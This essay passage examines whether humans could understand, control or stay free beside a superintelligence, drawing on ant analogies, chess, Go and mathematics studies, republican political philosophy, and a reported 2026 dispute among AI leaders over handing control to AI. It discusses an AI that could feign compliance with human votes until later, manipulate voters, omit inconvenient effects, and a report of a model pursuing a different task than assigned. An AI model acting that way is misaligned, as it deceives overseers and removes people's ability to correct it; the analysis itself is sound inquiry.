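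Humans face a different restriction in each of the next three memoirs, and a fungus kills the ants every time. In one, humans may study the world in their spare time but may act for the ants only as they did before, so they identify the fungus but do nothing about it. In another, they may only pass on information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are but cannot explain infection. This resembles proposals for an AI that answers questions and never acts. In the fifth memoir, humans may act on their science, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal drug, because no ant could understand it.

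In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except change what the ants hold sacred, such as the ant hill. The humans fill Mars with laboratories to help protect the colonies from new diseases, volcanoes and meteorites. The ants are very safe, but they never leave the Earth, because living elsewhere would require a slightly different hill. They might have liked to spread to other planets, but the humans have no way to ask them.

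The last memoir is by a spaceship engineer who works for the Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences. The Council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand, which is extrapolated volition for ants. It has decided, though its members disagreed, that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they age slowly and can watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that understood space travel would no longer be much like an ant.

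He concludes that no version is fully satisfactory, and that human concepts may likewise be too poor to give a superintelligence useful directions. He assumes that people's brains stay roughly as they are, so he leaves out enhancement as a way to understand more. He also considers whether the AI could do without directions. If there are moral facts, a superintelligence might discover and act on them. But those facts might favour letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards, which few people would accept.

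### Asking for results

Some of the ants' trouble comes from what the humans' instructions specify. In the second memoir, the humans get satisfaction from dead anteaters, although the ants need living ants. In the fifth, the rule limits which methods the humans may use. Somebody with an infected wound can ask to get better without naming an antibiotic. Likewise, if the ants could ask for their colonies to survive and leave the method open, the humans could develop the antifungal.

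People are far better able than ants to make such requests, because they have general concepts such as health, risk and fairness. They can ask for good things they haven't thought of, and ask what they should be asking for.

The broader the request, the more the AI has to decide. If people ask it to stop malaria, there is little doubt about what counts as success, although they would still need to rule out unacceptable methods. If they ask it to make their lives go well, it has to decide what a good life is. People could probably direct a superintelligence fairly well against harms they already know, but they would have much less control over which unfamiliar goods it pursued for them.

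### Whether humans can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the comparison with animals. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand any explanation. He thinks the human ability to create explanations is universal in much the same way that computers are. A cheap laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. On this view, a superior mind could be ahead of people only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with paper, libraries and computers. He regards the idea of a world that humans can't explain as a kind of belief in the supernatural.

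If Deutsch is right, the comparison with ants is misleading. Humans can explain things and ants can't, but no gap of that kind would separate a more intelligent AI from humans. Bostrom's comparison with a mouse at a calculus lecture would be misleading for the same reason.

This argument is weakest where it moves from computing to understanding. Somebody with a pencil and unlimited paper could in principle carry out every step of an AI's calculation by hand. At one step a second, it would take about 32 million years to reproduce one second of work by a machine that performs a million billion steps a second. Even a person who lived that long might get the right answer without understanding why it was right. Deutsch's argument therefore also depends on the claim that human minds can grasp any explanation, and no theorem establishes that.

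The evidence from science so far is unclear. Conitzer suggests that quantum physics may lie near the limit of human comprehension, because a century after its development people still have little intuitive grasp of it. But physicists understand a great deal of the theory even without a mental picture of it. They can derive its predictions, find mistakes in one another's calculations and design lasers with it. Conitzer finds it fairly plausible that language and culture let human intelligence reach ever further, but he sees no reason to be confident that nothing important lies beyond it.

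### Explanations longer than a life

Even if speed and memory were the only limits on human understanding, they could be severe for somebody who lives eighty years. Suppose an AI recommends a policy, and its full argument fills 100 million pages that nobody can shorten. A person who reads 20 pages a day for fifty years gets through 365,000 pages, so reading the whole argument would take about 274 such lifetimes.

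Long arguments of this kind exist in mathematics. Logicians have proved that in any standard system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, some theorems can be stated briefly but have only enormously long proofs. Adding a new axiom can shorten some of these proofs, but people then need a reason to believe the axiom.

Splitting the reading among 274 people would work if the parts of the argument could be understood mostly separately. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, and this causes little trouble because the wing designer can mostly ignore the radios. But if each page of the AI's argument relied on all the pages before it, the last reader would first have to absorb what the other 273 had read. Summaries would help only if they kept whatever the later pages needed.

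People could still inspect any page they chose. These checks would soon expose an AI that made frequent mistakes, but could easily miss a single false step. If one page in 100 million were wrong and people checked a million pages at random, they would have a 1% chance of finding it. A computer could check every page if the argument were fully formal, as a mathematical proof can be, but it could not check whether the assumptions about people and the world were true.

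Deutsch could fairly say that such an argument is still intelligible, since no page of it is beyond human ability. But that hardly helps somebody who has to vote on the policy. A useful standard would be whether people can understand the reasons before they have to decide. An explanation that takes three generations to absorb might be adequate for a question about the origin of the universe but useless for one about next year's harvest.

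Conitzer considers a superintelligence that understands every subject at roughly the level a very talented person could just barely reach in one subject after a lifetime of study, or that several generations could reach together. He thinks that with a gap this small, people could still contribute usefully to decisions, given a lot of effort and help. He doubts that the gap would stay so small, though many proposals for controlling superintelligence may depend on the unstated assumption that it will.

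### What chess and Go players learned

Games provide the earliest evidence of people learning from machines that outplay them. The chess program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched inside it for chess concepts that human players lacked. The final version, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, compares the search to finding a needle in a haystack.

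AlphaZero represents each chess position internally as a long list of numbers. A concept such as "this king is exposed" can correspond to a direction in the space of those numbers, with positions where the king is more exposed lying further along it. Schut and colleagues used mathematical optimisation to find directions that separated the program's preferred lines of play from worse ones it had considered. They kept the directions that looked new compared with human games and that another program could learn from examples.

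The researchers then tested four grandmasters. Each player tried to solve positions that illustrated the new concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar positions, and then tried new ones. All four did better the second time. They learned from the moves, without anyone stating the concepts in words.

Four players are too few to show how large the effect is. A more important limitation for coexistence is that the researchers discarded the concepts that another program couldn't learn. The study therefore shows that some machine-discovered ideas are teachable, but it gives little evidence of how many are.

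A study of a different chess program suggests that some concepts might be hard to teach. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a model that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the early stages of its processing, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper stages. In those deeper stages, the model may use ideas that human players don't have, or it may store familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

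The record for the board game Go is much longer. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have played. This took 58 billion simulated patterns of play, about 10,000 for every real move.

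Go players began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived in the mid-2010s. Shin and colleagues also found that players tried previously unseen moves more often, and that these moves became associated with better play. They suggest that the programs encouraged people to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

The improvement is good evidence that professionals could use what the programs revealed. It is weaker evidence that they understood it, because a copied move scores as well as one the player worked out. Even a professional who plays a move no human has played before might have copied it from a program.

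### A proof that two experts improved

Mathematics is a better test of understanding, because people want to know both whether a theorem is true and why. In 2026 an AI solved problems that researchers had been stuck on for decades, and two experts then reworked its solution.

One of the problems, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, or roughly a million for a thousand numbers. Another is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and the standard method takes about n³ steps for n points. Researchers had made only slight improvements to either method, and many assumed that no substantially faster one existed.

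An internal version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found faster methods for both. An Anthropic employee had told it to verify and improve some constructions in cryptography, but it developed the new algorithm instead, without further human input. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) say that Anthropic gave them the algorithm in September. They simplified and strengthened it, worked out further consequences, and used Claude to help with the writing and check details. Claude later produced a version of the main results that a computer has checked step by step.

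The central idea can be outlined briefly. Researchers already knew how to turn both problems into calculating some of the entries in the product of two tables of numbers. One table has N rows and only D columns, and the other has D rows and N columns. Their product has N² entries, but the task requires only about N²/√D of them. Calculating those one by one takes about N²√D operations, while calculating the whole product takes slightly more than N².

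The new algorithm starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which splits a large multiplication into a branching tree of small ones. It skips every branch that contributes nothing to the required entries. This saves work because many entries share all their small multiplications except one, which no other entry uses. With the right balance, about N²/D^(1/18) small multiplications are enough if N is at least D¹⁸. Each takes little work, so the total is clearly below N² when D is large.

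Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed, but they could understand and improve an algorithm they had been unable to find. This is encouraging for people living beside a superior mind. It is also encouraging that the explanation is much shorter than the search. Claude's session produced 16 million tokens, or around 12 million words, which would take about 100 days to read at eight hours a day. An expert can learn the main algorithm from one section of a paper.

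The practical benefit is tiny, however. For 3SUM, the number of steps falls from about n² to n^1.9992. With a billion numbers, that would save less than 2% even if each step took as long as before, and the algorithm adds an enormous overhead. Its value is almost entirely in what people learn from it. For example, computer scientists had spent years showing that if one of these problems was hard, many others were too. Because of those same connections, a faster method for one problem now leads to faster methods for many others.

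Alman and Vassilevska Williams also chose not to publish some slightly faster but much more complicated algorithms that they generated while working with Claude. They gave up almost nothing by choosing simplicity, but the same choice could mean giving up far more in medicine. If a treatment that doctors understood saved 60% of patients and one that nobody understood saved 95%, most patients would surely choose the second, and doctors would have a hard time arguing with them.

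### More proofs than readers

Two experts can spend weeks on one important algorithm. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that most of the results took around three hours of computing each. At three hours per family, the whole collection would have taken about 46 days of computing. A mathematician who needed a month to understand each family would need 31 years to understand them all.

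With 372 mathematicians, it would take a month. The difficulty is therefore a shortage of readers, not a limit on what they can grasp. But the shortage could become permanent if results kept arriving faster than people could absorb them. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao has warned of this kind of overload. He sees a lasting role for people in deciding which results matter and how to present them.

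Computers can take over much of the checking. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results in the release had a computer-checkable version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error turned up in a proof, and revised fourteen others. Checking shows whether a proof is correct, so people can rely on the theorem without following the proof. But checking doesn't show them what idea made the proof work or where else they could use that idea.

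Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who chairs a large preprint archive's editorial advisory board, suggested treating the release like a notebook found among a dead mathematician's papers. "Our job is to make sense of the notebook," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’*. This resembles the work of Chiang's scientists, except that mathematicians can ask a working AI questions.

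*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, about 85% of them graduate students. One respondent wrote of an AI's proof, "I know the proof is correct, but I don't know why it is correct." The respondent compared the proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is solid, but whoever crosses has never touched the valley walls and can't see why the bridge had to stand there.

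Another respondent needed the results of an AI-generated paper but couldn't understand the statement of its main theorem. None of the paper's human authors could explain it clearly, and the respondent's project had stalled for several weeks. A third sometimes asked AI to break down difficult arguments and found it harder each time to work through one alone. But a fourth could now understand papers much faster, because AI usually answered questions that would otherwise have waited for a meeting with an adviser.

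Brandenberger and colleagues describe their survey as informal. It spread through mailing lists and group chats, so these comments show what can happen but not how often. Although nearly everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. If many of them leave, fewer people will be there to interpret AI's results as those results multiply.

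### From a modest gap to a vast one

In all these cases, people already had most of what they needed to understand the machine. Grandmasters knew the rules of chess and what counted as winning. Alman and Vassilevska Williams knew the problems, the 1982 method and the theory that connected them, and lacked only one idea. A superintelligence might pursue questions that no human had posed, using a thousand new ideas that each depended on the others. People's success in these cases is weak evidence that they could understand that kind of work.

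The AI would also be a much better teacher. It could find the shortest explanation, adapt it to each reader and notice where somebody got lost. With its help, people should be able to understand far more than they could from a dead mathematician's notebook. But no teacher could explain infection to an ant, and nobody knows whether some subjects would be equally beyond humans.

People could make many decisions without full understanding. A patient can choose an operation without knowing any surgery if the surgeon explains that it carries a 5% risk of death and would probably add ten years of life. This works because the patient already understands what death and extra years of life mean. It would fail for a change whose main effects people had no concepts for. The AI could predict that they would be glad of the change afterwards, but they would have to take its word for that, as the ants would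 have to trust the Council.

People might also ask for less once an AI offered them choices. One mathematician in the survey missed obvious observations because they weren't among the AI's suggestions, and found it hard to look for a sixth idea after being given five. A superintelligence that listed five possible futures for humanity could have the same effect on a much larger scale, even if it were willing to provide a sixth.

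Even where the consequences are familiar, someone has to choose which ones to mention. An AI might truthfully report that a treatment adds ten years of life but leave out that it dulls grief. A one-page summary of a million-page argument omits nearly everything, and readers can't easily ask about an effect they don't suspect. They could have a second AI look for what the first left out, but they would be no better at checking the second.

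## Whether people can be free under a kind superior

Suppose a superintelligence never abuses its position. It tells people the truth, gives them what they ask for, and leaves them alone when they prefer it. Whether they are free depends on what freedom is, and political philosophers have two main answers.

On the more familiar view, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. Another view comes from the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and which the philosopher Philip Pettit has done much to revive. It holds that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. Republicans call such power domination, and they think it makes people unfree even if its holder never uses it.

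Pettit's standard case is a slave whose kindly master gives no orders and lets him spend every day as he likes. Pettit says this slave is not free at all, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it. If freedom were only the absence of interference, the slave would be as free as anyone else. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, cites another of Pettit's examples, a bridled horse that wanders where it pleases only because its rider lets it.

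On Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when the person subject to it doesn't control it. Suppose you want to drink less, so you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and tell her to return it only at a day's notice. If she refuses you the key tonight, she is interfering with you, but on your own terms. Pettit thinks laws can work similarly. A tax office takes people's money, but citizens can challenge the tax and vote out the government that set it.

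A person can therefore be free in either sense without being free in the other. The slave whose master never interferes is still dominated, while a taxpayer in a well-run democracy is interfered with but not dominated.

They also disagree about risk. If a kind AI had one chance in a thousand each year of turning unkind, the chance that it would turn at some point would be about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. People who care only about interference can take this risk seriously and still call themselves free until the AI turns, but a republican would say that they were unfree from the start.

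### Sparrow's argument

In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied Pettit's idea to superintelligence. He was responding to a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Some people like the idea. Luck quotes Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, as saying that we want to be the family pet. Sparrow thinks it would be a disaster even if the owner were kind. Luck breaks his argument into steps, which amount to this:

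1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should want nothing to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere in their choices without their control dominates them.
4. Even a friendly superintelligence could do that.
5. People should therefore not want even a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Hardly anyone denies that freedom is worth wanting, and the next two steps follow from what Pettit means by freedom and domination. The claim about friendly AI is the obvious one to dispute, since friendliness might seem to take away the AI's power to interfere at will.

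A friendly AI might interfere with people only for their own good. Sparrow argues that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Pettit takes the same view of paternalism. If I overrule you because I understand your interests better than you do, I am acting on my will rather than yours, even if I am right.

The AI might also ask people what they want and then do it, as civil servants are supposed to do for elected ministers. Sparrow thinks people would still not be free, because citizens are free under a government only if it justifies itself in terms they accept and they can stop it when it fails to convince them. Their last resort is to overthrow it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, so it would consult them only as long as it chose to.

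Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which is that free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People could hardly do that with a machine whose goodwill they depended on. The test identifies a useful symptom of domination but adds little to the argument, because someone might feel relaxed around an AI that could ruin them, as a well-treated dog does around its owner.

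A general worry about the republican idea is that it seems to make everyone unfree, since any ten of your neighbours could overpower you tonight if they decided to. Republicans can answer that the neighbours would first have to organise, and that the police and courts would act against them. Neither answer applies to a superintelligence, which would not need to organise and would have no police above it. Sparrow's claim that such an AI would dominate people is therefore hard to reject.

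It is less clear how bad this domination would be. The kind master's slave has practical reasons to complain, because he can't safely plan ahead and has to keep the master in a good mood. If an AI were completely reliable and people knew it, both problems would disappear and only its power over them would remain. Someone who judges a life by how it goes for the person living it may see nothing wrong with that, while a republican will think the main wrong is still there.

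### If God would dominate people too

Luck explains why this matters so much with an analogy. People board planes, although a few crash, because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home whatever the odds of a crash. Likewise, if life under a friendly superintelligence would be bad, people can decide not to build one without working out how likely it is to be friendly.

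His reply to Sparrow replaces the AI with God. He borrows a deliberately minimal idea of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who describes a being that is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne argues that such a being must also be perfectly good, because it always knows which action is best and has no irrational urges. This God might never intervene in the world, but could at any time. People could not remove God from power or meet God as an equal, and they would have no control over what God did for their benefit. If Sparrow's argument works against a friendly AI, it seems to show that people should also want God not to exist.

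Anyone who hopes there is a God must therefore reject one of Sparrow's steps. The comparison won't persuade people who are happy with the conclusion, such as the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who has written that he hopes there is no God.

Luck looks for a difference between God and a friendly AI that would save believers from this result, and finds none. He then argues that people should not want to be completely free. In one story, humanity builds an AI that can never act against human interests. New technology gradually makes people decadent and fearful, and they destroy or conquer every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. The second story is the same, except that the AI can act against human interests and stops the attacks. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, although the AI in it dominates humanity. He concludes that people should want what he calls optimal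 freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while something could still stop them for the right reasons.

Luck thus accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and denies only that this has to be bad. His story partly supports him. Even somebody who cared only about domination might prefer the second future, because in the first one humans dominate everybody else. But the story only justifies a power to stop people from attacking others, not a power to control what they read or whom they marry. Luck agrees that interference has drawbacks. He would not want anyone to step in when a parent scolds a child a little too harshly, though he would if the parent burned the child with a cigarette. But a superintelligence would decide where that line fell, and people would have no way to move it back.

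Luck also compares the AI with parents, who have a great deal of uncontrolled power over their children. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have this power, because nobody could remove it without destroying the intimacy and care that children need. She wants parents to dominate their children as little as they can. Luck admits that the comparison is weaker for adults. Children also grow up, and in the meantime courts and social workers can take them away from a cruel parent. A superintelligence's power over humanity would have no such end date or supervision.

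Luck isn't particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate people, so he disagrees with Sparrow less than it seems. Both think that people would lose some freedom, and Luck thinks the loss could be worth it if the AI were good enough.

### Three possible escapes

People might keep their freedom if the AI could not change its own commitments. Sparrow requires an AI that could not act against people, not just one that never will. He also suspects that a system with such fixed limits on its desires would not be a genuine agent. Luck answers this well by pointing out that most people are incapable of really wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents.

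The content of the commitments is a more serious problem. If engineers fixed an AI's idea of human interests in 2030 and nobody could alter it, people in 2430 would still be governed by a 400-year-old view of what was good for them. They would be safe from the AI's whims but would have no more control than before.

It would be better to fix a procedure, for example by making the AI unable to refuse any change to its instructions that people adopt in a fair vote. That would make it like the friend with the key, who interferes only on terms you can change. But an AI that always obeyed the vote would also help with the attack in Luck's story, so people can't have both complete control over the AI and complete protection from their own worst decisions. People would also need to know that the commitment was real, because an AI that planned to ignore the vote in fifty years could behave perfectly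 until then.

Another possible escape is to have several AIs that check one another. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said he would rather see several competing AI efforts than one. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* quotes him naming as the two great dangers that people cede control to AI and can't recover it, and that one person, company or country becomes far too powerful. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) discusses a related proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak. Barak wants well-behaved AIs to use their lead to keep badly behaved ones too weak to endanger the world, while humans use AI monitoring to stay in charge of all of them.

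Rivalry among AIs would make it harder for any one of them to interfere at will, but it would not put people in control. A medieval peasant might escape a cruel lord by appealing to the king, but he had to hope the king would take his side. Suppose there are ten AIs, and people vote each year on how much computing power each one gets. If one AI ignores the result, the other nine have a good reason to enforce it, since they want its share. People then have real power while the AIs stay divided, but if all ten agree to end the vote, people have no one left to appeal to.

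A right to leave would help people much as the right to resign helps an employee, who has less to fear from a boss if there are other jobs. But a superintelligence could stop people from leaving whenever it liked, unless they could go somewhere it couldn't follow. Leaving might also mean giving up a great deal. If people who stayed lived for a thousand years in good health and people who left died at eighty, most would feel they had no real choice. A right to leave would work best if there were several AIs, because people who disliked one could move to another without giving up modern medicine.

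None of these arrangements would make people fully free by Pettit's standard, but they could still be worth having. Pettit holds that freedom from domination comes in degrees, and people whose AI had nine rivals would have more of it than people whose AI had none.

### Decisions that stay your own

In *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, Vladimir Nesov compares a superintelligence with the laws of physics. When you raise your arm, physics carries out the action, and somebody who knew enough physics might have predicted it, but most people would still say that you decided to raise your arm. Nesov argues that a superintelligence could likewise foresee your decisions and carry them out without taking them away from you, and that you lose your agency only if you stop influencing what happens.

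But an AI could also change you. Suppose a nurse called Marta is deciding whether to quit and compose music. If an AI spent an afternoon persuading her to become an accountant, or rewired her brain so that she loved accounting, she would sincerely ask for accountancy training. Nesov needs some way to say that this request isn't really hers.

He therefore considers all the ways Marta's life could go, under every possible influence. He sets aside the histories in which something overwrites her mind or an extremely skilled swindler deceives her. Many of the remaining histories have no superintelligence. In others, she gradually gets a little better at thinking and has better tools for it. Her legitimate decisions are the ones she reaches across these remaining histories. If she ends up composing in nearly all of them, then composing is what she would decide, even if an AI might get her to say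 something else on a particular occasion.

Nesov concludes from this that a superintelligence can't do Marta's deciding for her. A procedure that skips how she would decide is no longer following her decision, and if the AI helps too much, the decision belongs partly to the AI. He accepts that a superintelligence might ignore people, just as an asteroid might hit them. He claims only that being much less intelligent doesn't by itself make people's own decisions unnecessary.

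The method leaves open two large questions: which influences are improper, and how to combine histories that end differently. Nesov wants the person to decide most of this within the histories themselves, and he expects the process to settle on a stable answer, but it might settle on more than one. Suppose that in some histories Marta relies on her church for advice, and in others on friends who have left it. In each set of histories, she might come to see the advice she received in the other set as a kind of manipulation, and the method provides no way to decide which Marta to believe.

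The real Marta might also disagree with the result. If she says she wants to go on nursing, but the AI reports that she would choose music in 95% of her legitimate histories, enrolling her at a conservatory against her will would plainly be interference. Nesov also allows that people might exist mainly in the superintelligence's imagination, though he concedes that this may be too much for most readers.

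His account explains what makes a decision yours, but not what would protect it. A master who always did what his slave would have decided would still be a master. The account does help with the voting schemes, however. An AI could obey every vote and still get whatever it wanted by influencing the voters, so voting would give humans very little control unless the votes reflected what people would have decided without that influence.

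### People who always defer

One reader of Nesov's essay objects that he has missed how people would really lose their freedom. They would defer to the AI and stop developing their own skills. Even resisting a short-term urge is partly a skill, which people may never acquire without practice.

Nesov replies that he is answering a different claim, that humans would naturally become unnecessary for arranging their own influence. He thinks people's decisions in the hypothetical histories are enough to lead them towards greater ability. That may be true of the Marta who spends those histories working things out. But if the real Marta has let an AI choose her meals, friends and jobs for forty years, she has very little ability to decide anything, even with a perfect record of what she would have decided.

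This already happens in a similar way to people who rely on machines. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of autopilots could weaken their ability to recover a plane in trouble. The mathematician who found it harder each time to work through an argument without AI described a similar loss. In both cases deferring was easier each time, and no AI wanted people to become dependent. Deferring to a superintelligence would usually also give a better result.

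This matters more for republican freedom than for freedom as non-interference. Nobody interferes with a person who chooses to defer, so on the second view she remains free. But republican freedom requires people to challenge those in power, and they can't do that if they have forgotten how to judge a decision. A society could keep the legal right to overrule its AI long after anyone could use that right sensibly. The AI could encourage practice, perhaps by refusing to advise people on some matters until they had tried for themselves. But that would be another chosen delay, and the AI would again be deciding what was good for them.

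The economist Jakub Growiec doubts that humanity as a whole would ever stop minding a loss of control. He argues that people generally try to maximise their control over the world around them. They try to survive, gather resources, use them efficiently, and find new ways of doing all three. He infers that humanity's extrapolated volition will always include continued existence and control over its own future. He thinks that even a bloodless and apparently pleasant loss of control could be a dystopia, though he calls this an intuition he can't prove.

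The evidence for Growiec's view is mixed. People do seek control, but often as a means to something else. Passengers are glad to let a pilot fly the plane, and most patients don't want to direct their own surgery. If people want control mainly because it keeps them safe and well fed, they might stop wanting it once an AI reliably provided both. But passengers and patients hand over a single task for a few hours and expect to get control back afterwards. It is much harder to find people who would willingly give up all say over their lives for good.

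Growiec thinks a future with a superintelligence can be good only if it pursues humanity's extrapolated volition, which is what people would want on reflection. But if that includes control, the AI would have to give its power back, or keep it and fail to give people one of the things they most wanted. Growiec says he can't imagine any concrete path to a good outcome.

### The dispute of November 2026

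In November 2026 leaders of AI companies began arguing in public about whether humans should ever hand over decisions to superintelligent AI. On November 25 the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, believed humans should. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, they reportedly believe that humans will hand over authority and should do so safely rather than fight to keep it. Critics told Axios that this could gradually erode free will. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes the Axios report on an old Anthropic slide that came out in a lawsuit and described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

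The reported view is defensible. If people can't keep control of something far more intelligent than they are, carefully handing control to an AI with good values may be much safer than a struggle they are bound to lose. People who argue this way care mainly about what the AI would do with its authority. Their position fits the idea of freedom as non-interference, or else they accept, as Luck does, that some domination is worth having. Mowshowitz also calls the Axios framing uncharitable, since everyone who uses AI lets it make some decisions, as he does whenever it writes code for him.

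Altman had criticised the idea of a handover earlier that month. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reports him saying that it would be "a terrible sales pitch" if curing cancer meant losing all agency, control and voice in the future. He is relying on the republican idea, because his complaint would hold even if the AI cured every cancer and never harmed anyone. His fear of ceding control and not getting it back is the same complaint. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he also opposed a gradual transfer of control, whether accidental or intentional, and said that companies would have to allow for the competitive pressures pushing them towards one.

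Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on November 22 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He wanted technology that would give all humans greater agency. In the same post, quoted at length in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he said he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Wang's objection to a handover is republican too, and his doubt about control is close to Sparrow's claim that people couldn't restrain such an AI. Together, the objection and the doubt seem to imply that nobody should build an AI that powerful. Wang didn't say so outright, but he wanted the industry to leave what he called its default path.

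Amodei answered the Axios report the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, and that even if they were right, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". It is the most clearly republican statement in the dispute, because it rejects rule by an AI even if the AI would rule well. An Anthropic spokesperson added that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

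Mowshowitz checked Amodei's earlier public statements and found them consistent with the post. The Straits Times cites two remarks that fit it less well. In February 2026 Amodei spoke of wanting to hand control to AI when lives or safety were at stake. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders and order humans around.

His post offers a way to reconcile at least the first of these by separating governing from performing a task. He opposes letting AI run the world, but he has mixed views on letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole piece of software. That could save many lives, but it could also put people out of work or let AI improve faster than anyone could control. He also says people may prefer to do some things themselves. In these cases he weighs benefits against harms and doesn't treat a loss of control as wrong in itself.

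This distinction is sensible for single tasks. The passengers in a self-driving car can get out, and a regulator can take the whole fleet off the road, so the car doesn't dominate anyone. The distinction is harder to apply to larger tasks. Agarwal (2026), in *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*, reports that Altman eventually wants to hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI. That could still count as a task if a human board had the power to dismiss the AI and understood enough to know when it should. If the board approved everything the AI proposed because nobody could follow its reasons, the AI would in effect be governing the company.

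Handing AI many small tasks could also end with it governing people, without anyone deciding that it should. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, fears the same kind of gradual disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that OpenAI published as his own view, he argues that managers who only slow their company's AI down have a strong incentive to step back. If managers everywhere did so, humans would lose control of the economy without voting to give it up. Ball allows that humans might benefit enormously if the machines cared about them. He still doesn't consider this a positive vision, so he too is judging it by more than whether anyone interferes with people.

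Amodei accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. He has a point, since OpenAI and Meta are also building AI that can do larger and larger tasks alone. But the charge also applies to Anthropic. According to The Straits Times, the company said in its stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its own codebase in September, and that each version speeds up the development of the next. Amodei wrote that people may want limits on this process but did not say where to set them.

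Mowshowitz thinks none of the companies has a workable plan for keeping humans in charge of superintelligence. Apart from not building it at all, every alternative he knows of to handing over control looks to him either worse or too unstable to last. Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion, but he would object to a friendly superintelligence even if the handover went perfectly, whereas Mowshowitz's complaint here is mostly that nobody knows how to avoid a handover.

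Obsolete replies to Amodei that democratic control should begin with a decision about whether to build such AI, before people are asked how they would adjust it. When CBS asked Amodei in September whether he would hand his company over to governments, he was unsure but open to some kind of joint oversight by several elected governments. Governments can still regulate AI companies or shut them down. They probably couldn't do either to a superintelligence with the power that Sparrow describes, so any vote on whether to have one would need to happen before it was built.

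## Whether being second makes human lives worse

Someone who didn't mind that a superintelligence could dominate them might still dislike living beside it simply because it was better than they were. How bad this would be depends on what "better" means. Humans would certainly be inferior in ability, but they might or might not be inferior in usefulness, social esteem or moral worth.

Suppose Ana is the only doctor in a village, and an AI arrives that diagnoses illnesses far more accurately than she can. This makes her less useful only if the AI has time for every patient and the patients don't care who treats them. If it can see ten people a day and forty are waiting, she will be as busy as ever. She loses esteem only if her neighbours compare her with the AI rather than with other doctors, and if they admired her for her diagnoses rather than for her willingness to treat them in the middle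 of the night.

Being worse at diagnosis also doesn't make Ana matter less. It would only if moral worth rose with ability, and few people believe this about one another. When two patients are in equal pain, for example, Ana doesn't give more morphine to the cleverer one.

Usefulness is the most vulnerable of the three. A superintelligence could run enough copies of itself to see every patient in the world, and then only people who wanted a human doctor would need Ana. The AI's greater ability is much weaker evidence that people would compare themselves with it, or that it would matter more than they do.

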